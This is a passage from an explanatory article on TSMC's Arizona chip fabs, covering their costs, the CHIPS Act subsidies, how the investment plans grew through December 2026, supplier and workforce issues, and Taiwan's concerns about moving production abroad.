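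The lowest estimate comes from TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), in which the analyst Dan Hutcheson put the extra cost of processing a wafer in Arizona at just under 10%. He used a model that calculates costs machine by machine, which TechInsights sells and whose inputs outsiders can't check. Labor is far more expensive in the United States but makes up less than 2% of the total cost, while equipment accounts for well over two-thirds. Hutcheson also treated Chang's figure as a construction cost and wrote it as "150% more", when Chang's estimate was 150% of the Taiwanese cost.

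The extra cost to customers differs from the extra cost to TSMC, because TSMC decides how much to pass on. In July 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that chips from Arizona cost 5% to 20% more but were worth it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US-Made TSMC Chips Are 20% More Expensive Than Taiwanese Ones*.

### How a large construction gap becomes a small wafer gap

The construction and wafer figures can both be right. In an illustrative example with round numbers that do not come from TSMC, a fab in Taiwan costs $10 billion, of which $2 billion is for the building and $8 billion is for the tools, as the industry calls its machines. In Arizona, the building costs four times as much and the tools cost the same. Depreciation spreads these costs over the years the company uses the assets, here 20 for the building and five for the tools.

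| | Taiwan | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Tools | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Total investment | $10 billion | $16 billion |
| Yearly depreciation of the building | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Yearly depreciation of the tools | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Total yearly depreciation | $1.7 billion | $2.0 billion |

The Arizona fab costs 60% more to build and equip, but its yearly depreciation is only about 18% higher. The gap per wafer is smaller, because a wafer's cost also includes chemicals, power and labor. If the tools make up 70% of the cost of a Taiwanese wafer, the extra $0.3 billion in yearly depreciation raises that cost by about 13%. That increase is a little above Hutcheson's estimate and within Su's range.

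These periods are close to TSMC's own. The company generally depreciates machinery over five years and buildings over up to 20. Depreciating the building over a shorter period would widen the gap. Over ten years, for example, the yearly totals would be $1.8 billion in Taiwan and $2.4 billion in Arizona, or a third more. The date depreciation starts also matters, because a fab under construction ties up money before any depreciation appears in the accounts. TSMC's auditor treated that date as a key matter in TSMC's *2022Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2023).

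The example leaves out the cost of capital. TSMC has to spend an extra $6 billion upfront. If its investors expect a return of 8%, that money costs $480 million a year, more than the additional depreciation. The example also leaves out higher running costs, imported supplies, the training of new staff and any difference in output. After five years, when TSMC has fully depreciated the tools, only the building's depreciation remains, at four times the Taiwanese amount. Real fabs are also larger than the one in the example. TechSpot puts the cost of building and equipping a 2nm fab at $25 billion to $35 billion.

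### The CHIPS Act award

The CHIPS Act offers chipmakers grants, loans and a tax credit. On April 8, 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce and TSMC announced preliminary terms for a grant of up to $6.6 billion and loans of up to $5 billion. In return, TSMC raised its planned investment from $40 billion to $65 billion. It agreed to add 2nm chips to the plans for its second fab and to build a third fab for 2nm or newer chips by the end of the decade.

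Nikkei Asia's headline that day described TSMC as "securing" the grant, which was premature because preliminary terms do not bind either side. The department still had to examine the project and negotiate a contract. It finalized the award on November 15, 2024, two months before President Biden left office, with the amounts unchanged. The government pays the grant in stages as TSMC meets targets for construction and production. TSMC also agreed to share some of its profits if they are much higher than expected, and not to buy back shares for five years, with some exceptions.

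The tax credit could be worth more than the grant. It originally returned 25% of the qualifying cost of a chip plant, including its machines, and even a company that owes little tax can receive the credit as a payment. A law of July 2025 raised the rate to 35% for plants and machines that enter service from 2026. Companies must still begin construction by the end of 2026, the deadline in the original CHIPS Act, so a fab that TSMC starts later would not qualify.

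In the example above, a 35% credit on the whole $16 billion would return $5.6 billion. The Arizona fab would then cost $10.4 billion, almost the same as the one in Taiwan before any Taiwanese tax breaks. Some of the spending may not qualify.

### The comparison with Japan

Japan's subsidy looks far more generous than the American one at first glance. Japan promised up to 476 billion yen, about $3.5 billion at the time, for TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, which began mass production at the end of 2024. TSMC estimated in February 2022 that the fab would cost about $8.6 billion, so the subsidy covered roughly 40%. The American grant covered about 10% of the $65 billion plan.

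But this comparison leaves out the American tax credit. If all $65 billion qualified, a 25% credit would bring the total subsidy to about 35% of the investment, and a 35% credit would bring it to about 45%. The two governments may therefore be paying similar shares, but Kumamoto makes much older types of chips, for image sensors and cars, while Arizona makes processors for phones and AI. TSMC also shares ownership of the Kumamoto fab with Japanese customers, including Sony.

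### Arguments for and against the subsidy

Supporters see the money as insurance. Taiwan has more than 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chips, according to Patel and colleagues, who argue that losing it would do far more damage than the 2021 chip shortage. The government estimates that shortage cost the US economy about $240 billion. The $6.6 billion grant is less than 3% of that, so it would pay for itself if it gave the country a 3% chance of avoiding a loss on that scale. With the tax credit included, the chance would have to be about 10% or more. This calculation favors the subsidy, however, because the shortage was mostly in older chips, which the Arizona fabs don't make, and because Arizona could replace only part of Taiwan's output.

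Chang, the most prominent critic, called the American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility" on the same podcast. He thought that tens of billions of dollars would not be enough and that the resulting chips would cost too much to compete on world markets. The estimates from Hutcheson and Su suggest that he was too pessimistic about the cost of each chip, at least while customers are short of supply. His warning about the supply chain has more support. Patel and colleagues, who favor the investment, also found that the CHIPS Act has too little money to bring all of TSMC's suppliers to the United States.

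Another objection is that TSMC doesn't need the subsidy. It held about $110 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026, and it had announced $40 billion of the investment before it received any award. But TSMC had asked for support from the beginning, and the CHIPS Act was already law when the company announced the $40 billion plan, so it may have been counting on the money.

TSMC has since raised its planned investment from $65 billion to $265 billion, and the governments involved have announced no further grants, which makes it harder to argue that the original grant was decisive. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the latest $100 billion to a trade deal with Taiwan, while Wei also cited demand from American customers. Government support may still have played a part, through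 the larger tax credit or in undisclosed ways. When an analyst mentioned Washington's backing for Intel in July 2026, Wei replied that TSMC had government support too, "although we don't announce it".

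## Production and expansion during the AI boom, 2025 to December 2026

TSMC's planned spending in Arizona quadrupled from $65 billion at the start of March 2025 to $265 billion in July 2026, in two increases of $100 billion each. C.C. Wei announced the first at the White House with President Trump, and the second on the day of TSMC's quarterly earnings call.

| Date | Planned total | What the plan covers |
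|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | about $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | about $40 billion | Two fabs |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center |

The last row follows the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce counted 12 facilities, which is the same total without the research center. TSMC says on its project page that it intends to build "several more" fabs for 2nm and newer chips, as well as packaging plants, but doesn't give a number. Four fabs for $100 billion would cost $25 billion each, the bottom of TechSpot's range for a 2nm fab, so the budget looks tight if TSMC also builds packaging plants.

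### Why the plan grew

Wei attributed both increases to customers, and there is good evidence that they wanted more chips from Arizona. American clients accounted for a record 76% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nikkei Asia. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Wei moved the start of production at the second fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged TSMC to hurry. The earlier date is harder to explain if TSMC only wanted to please a government, since it could have done that by announcing a large sum and then building slowly.

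The U.S. Department of Commerce attributes the July increase to the January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan, which provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the chip supply chain to the United States. According to 凤凰网's *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基* (2026), a Chinese report on the December groundbreaking, Trump has also credited tariffs, since companies that make their products in the United States don't pay import duties on them.

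These explanations overlap, as they did in 2020. Many of the companies that would pay a tariff on imported chips are TSMC's customers, so they may want chips from Arizona partly to avoid the tariff.

TSMC was also preparing to expand well before July. In January 2026 it bought land for $197 million, with room for at least five more fabs, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). Demand for AI chips probably explains why TSMC needed so much new capacity. Political pressure and shortages of land and electricity in Taiwan likely help explain why so much of that capacity is in Arizona, where building costs several times as much as in Taiwan.

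### Cheng's visit in October 2025

Cheng went to Arizona in October 2025, between the two increases, and found the suppliers in a much better mood than they had been in Nikkei Asia's earlier stories. Her November feature follows several of them, starting with the cleanroom builder UIS. Its US president, C.M. Lai, had been about to retire when UIS offered him the job. He told her, "Back in 2023, I didn't know how long the dark tunnel would be."

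In the early days, Thomas Liu of UIS and his colleagues started at 5 a.m., did hands-on work until about 5 p.m. and then planned the next day until 8 or 9. Liu remembered engineers in their twenties falling asleep as soon as they sat down. Working from the "trailer city" beside the site helped the suppliers solve problems together. UIS dealt with component shortages by setting up its own warehouses and qualifying more local suppliers.

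Cheng visited the Chang Chun chemical plant in Casa Grande, an hour south of Intel's campus. The company had shrunk the plant because of high costs, and it was entering trial production. Calvin Su, who runs the plant, had been on site since 2021 and had handled everything from buying the land to hiring staff.

Smaller suppliers were sharing facilities so they didn't all have to build their own. Kuang Ming, for example, stored its sulfuric acid in warehouses belonging to Sunlit Chemical, one of the first suppliers to open a plant in Arizona. The distributor Topco was offering local services to companies that could not afford a full American branch. The feature's main theme is that no chipmaker can succeed alone, and TSMC's spokesperson, Nina Kao, told Cheng much the same.

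Several suppliers were expanding again. LCY said it was finally ready to start building its Arizona plant. Rayzher Industrial, a construction and engineering company, was sending about 50 people and planned to have roughly 100 by 2027. Investors had also become more confident, and the market values of UIS and Marketech had each risen by more than 60% since the start of the year.

The change in tone partly reflects real progress. TSMC had a working fab and far larger plans, and the suppliers could expect orders for years. It also reflects whom Cheng quoted. Most of them either sell to chipmakers or promote Arizona, and none represents the unions that had fought TSMC in 2023. The stories about delays had relied on unnamed sources, but nearly all of these people spoke under their own names, which suppliers can do at little risk when business is good.

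In the feature, Cheng reported that 5,000 to 6,000 construction workers were on TSMC's site each day and forecast that the number would rise to around 12,000. A year later it was 12,000 to 15,000, according to Cirrone (2026) in *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion*. The workforce was then roughly back to its mid-2023 level.

### The fabs in December 2026

Only the first fab is selling chips. TSMC is building or preparing four others.

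| Plant | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | Making 4nm chips | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | Building complete, for 3nm chips | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | Under construction, for 2nm and A16 chips | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Early construction | By 2030, according to Electronics360 |
| Fifth fab | Groundbreaking on December 4 | No date announced |
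| First packaging plant | Early construction | By 2029 |

A16 and A14 are TSMC's names for the nodes that follow 2nm, roughly 1.6nm and 1.4nm. Most of the dates for the first three fabs come from TSMC statements collected in GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

The first fab has several large customers. Apple says it will get more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, for products including iPhones, iPads and watches, GeekRadar reported. These may supply fewer than 100 million devices, because one device can contain several of the chips. Apple has not said what share of its chips comes from Phoenix. AMD also uses Arizona chips in its server processors.

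The yield in Arizona is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The city has an interest in the project's success, but the claim fits the high yields of the 2024 trial production. It also weakens an old argument against making chips in the United States, that American plants would waste more wafers.

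TSMC finished the structure of the second fab in 2025. A fab can take a year to start production after its equipment is moved in, so the machines should be arriving by the end of 2026 for TSMC to meet its new production date.

TSMC has more time to finish the third fab. Evertiq (2025) reported that the company had broken ground on it by late April 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended an event there. If it took as long to build as the first fab, about three and a half years, it would be ready in late 2028. In April 2026 TSMC confirmed that it had begun early work on the fourth fab and the first packaging plant, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

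### The fifth fab and the $365 billion

On December 4, 2026, Trump and Wei attended the groundbreaking for the fifth fab. TSMC also presented its new South Campus, which brings the site to about 2,000 acres (800 hectares). The site will eventually make and package chips from 4nm to A14, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

Wei joked that every meeting with Trump cost him another $100 billion. Trump took this as a new promise and told the audience that the total was now $365 billion. When Lutnick said $265 billion in his own speech, Trump leaned over and corrected him, and Lutnick apologized and changed the figure. Some news outlets also reported new money. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026), published by Fox Business, gave a potential total of $365 billion.

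TSMC corrected the number the same day, telling Reuters that its "official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion" and that Wei had already mentioned the $100 billion in July (Reuters, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). The White House still repeated the $365 billion figure in a press release on December 5 (EconoTimes, *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona*, 2026).

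TSMC's figure of $265 billion is the right one to use, rather than Trump's $365 billion. Wei's speech was easy to misunderstand because he said he had come to announce an additional $100 billion. He was adding it to the $165 billion of March 2025, according to 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026). Trump's own description of the campus also matches the smaller figure. 黃 (2026), in *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*, reported that he spoke of about four fabs on top of the six fabs and two packaging plants already planned. That is the same as the July plan and includes no further plants that would account for another $100 billion.

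The job numbers differ too. TSMC expects about 78,000 jobs in total: more than 40,000 in construction, over 18,000 on site and over 20,000 indirect. The White House promised more than 100,000 direct jobs.

Trump also said that the fifth fab would make the world's first 1.4nm chips, which is unlikely. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14, its 1.4nm process, in 2028. If the fifth fab took as long to build as the first, it would open in mid-2030, so the first A14 chips would almost certainly come from another plant, probably in Taiwan. TSMC has not announced when Arizona will make A14 chips.

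### From an Arizona wafer to an Nvidia accelerator

Much of the work on Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia's AI processors, still happens in Asia. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC makes Blackwell chips in both Taiwan and Arizona. The Phoenix chips start as a blank wafer in the first fab, where machines build up their circuits layer by layer. The finished wafer holds many copies of the processor, but none can run an AI model yet.

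The next step is advanced packaging. Workers and machines cut the wafer into pieces called dies and join two of them to stacks of very fast memory in a single package. The memory comes from other companies, mostly in South Korea. TSMC has no packaging plant operating in Arizona, so the wafers have to be shipped to Taiwan. The accelerator is complete only after packaging and final testing, and it may then return to the United States to go into a server.

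TSMC is still expanding packaging in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how Taibao, a town of about 40,000 people surrounded by sugarcane fields, is becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases. If a blockade cut off Taiwan today, TSMC would have nowhere in the United States to package its Blackwell wafers into accelerators.

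It is uncertain when this gap will close. In January 2026 Electronics360 reported that TSMC's two packaging plants in Arizona would start operating by 2028, but in April TSMC executives said the first would start in 2029. At the December ceremony, TSMC gave no date and didn't say which chips the plants would package. Nvidia releases new processors about once a year, so by 2029 its main products will be several generations past Blackwell. The first accelerator that TSMC both makes and packages in Arizona will probably be one of those newer products.

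### Water and workers

Chip plants use a lot of water, and Phoenix is in a desert. Mayor Kate Gallego told Nikkei Asia that the city has spent $205 million on water, wastewater and streets for the chip industry. TSMC is building a recycling plant that should let it reuse at least 90% of its water, but it expects to finish the plant only in 2028, after the second fab is due to start production.

Permits may be less of a problem for the later fabs, because TSMC and the city already have the 18,000 rules they drew up for the first one. But suppliers need their own approvals. Su said that Chang Chun had to learn the local regulations from scratch, and new suppliers will have to do the same.

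Finding staff looks harder. TSMC had more than 3,000 employees in Arizona in November 2025 and more than 3,500 in July 2026. At that rate, reaching 18,000 would take almost 20 years. Hiring should speed up as new fabs open, and TSMC offers free training for technicians, who don't need a college degree. But Intel is expanding nearby and needs many of the same people.

The first fab relied heavily on workers from Taiwan, but some contractors have since hired much more locally. UIS recruited nearly all of its 380 Arizona employees in the state. This is weak evidence about the engineers who run production, because they need experience with TSMC's own processes, which the first American recruits had to get in Taiwan. TSMC will need many more such engineers to open several fabs within a few years, so visas are likely to remain an issue.

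### The worry in Taiwan

The chip industry makes up about 15% of Taiwan's economy. Cheng reported in her November feature that some people there fear it will lose its lead as TSMC and its suppliers invest so much abroad. The July 2026 expansion gave them more reason to worry. Once TSMC has finished all the fabs it has announced, about 30% of its capacity for 2nm and newer chips will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix.

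Lai of UIS disagreed, telling Cheng that the industry could not do all of its growing in Taiwan because the island is short of land, electricity and, in the longer term, talent. "It's not about hollowing out the local economy," he said. He saw the overseas plants as a way for Taiwan to extend its influence and abilities. Lai's company earns money from building abroad, but in 2020 one of Nikkei's sources had pointed to similar shortages. TSMC has also kept investing at home, expanding in Taibao.

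Taiwan's suppliers may matter more in the long run than the number of fabs. Joe Chou, who runs Rayzher, told Cheng that companies in Taiwan sit close together and work as one system, while supply chains overseas are more scattered. This gives Taiwan a large advantage, and the second $250 billion in the trade deal is meant to move part of it to the United States.

Taiwan still gets the newest technology first, but its head start is shrinking. TSMC planned to make 3nm chips in Tainan from 2022, five years before the date it now gives for Arizona. The gap for A14 could be about two years if the fifth fab makes those chips and opens in 2030.
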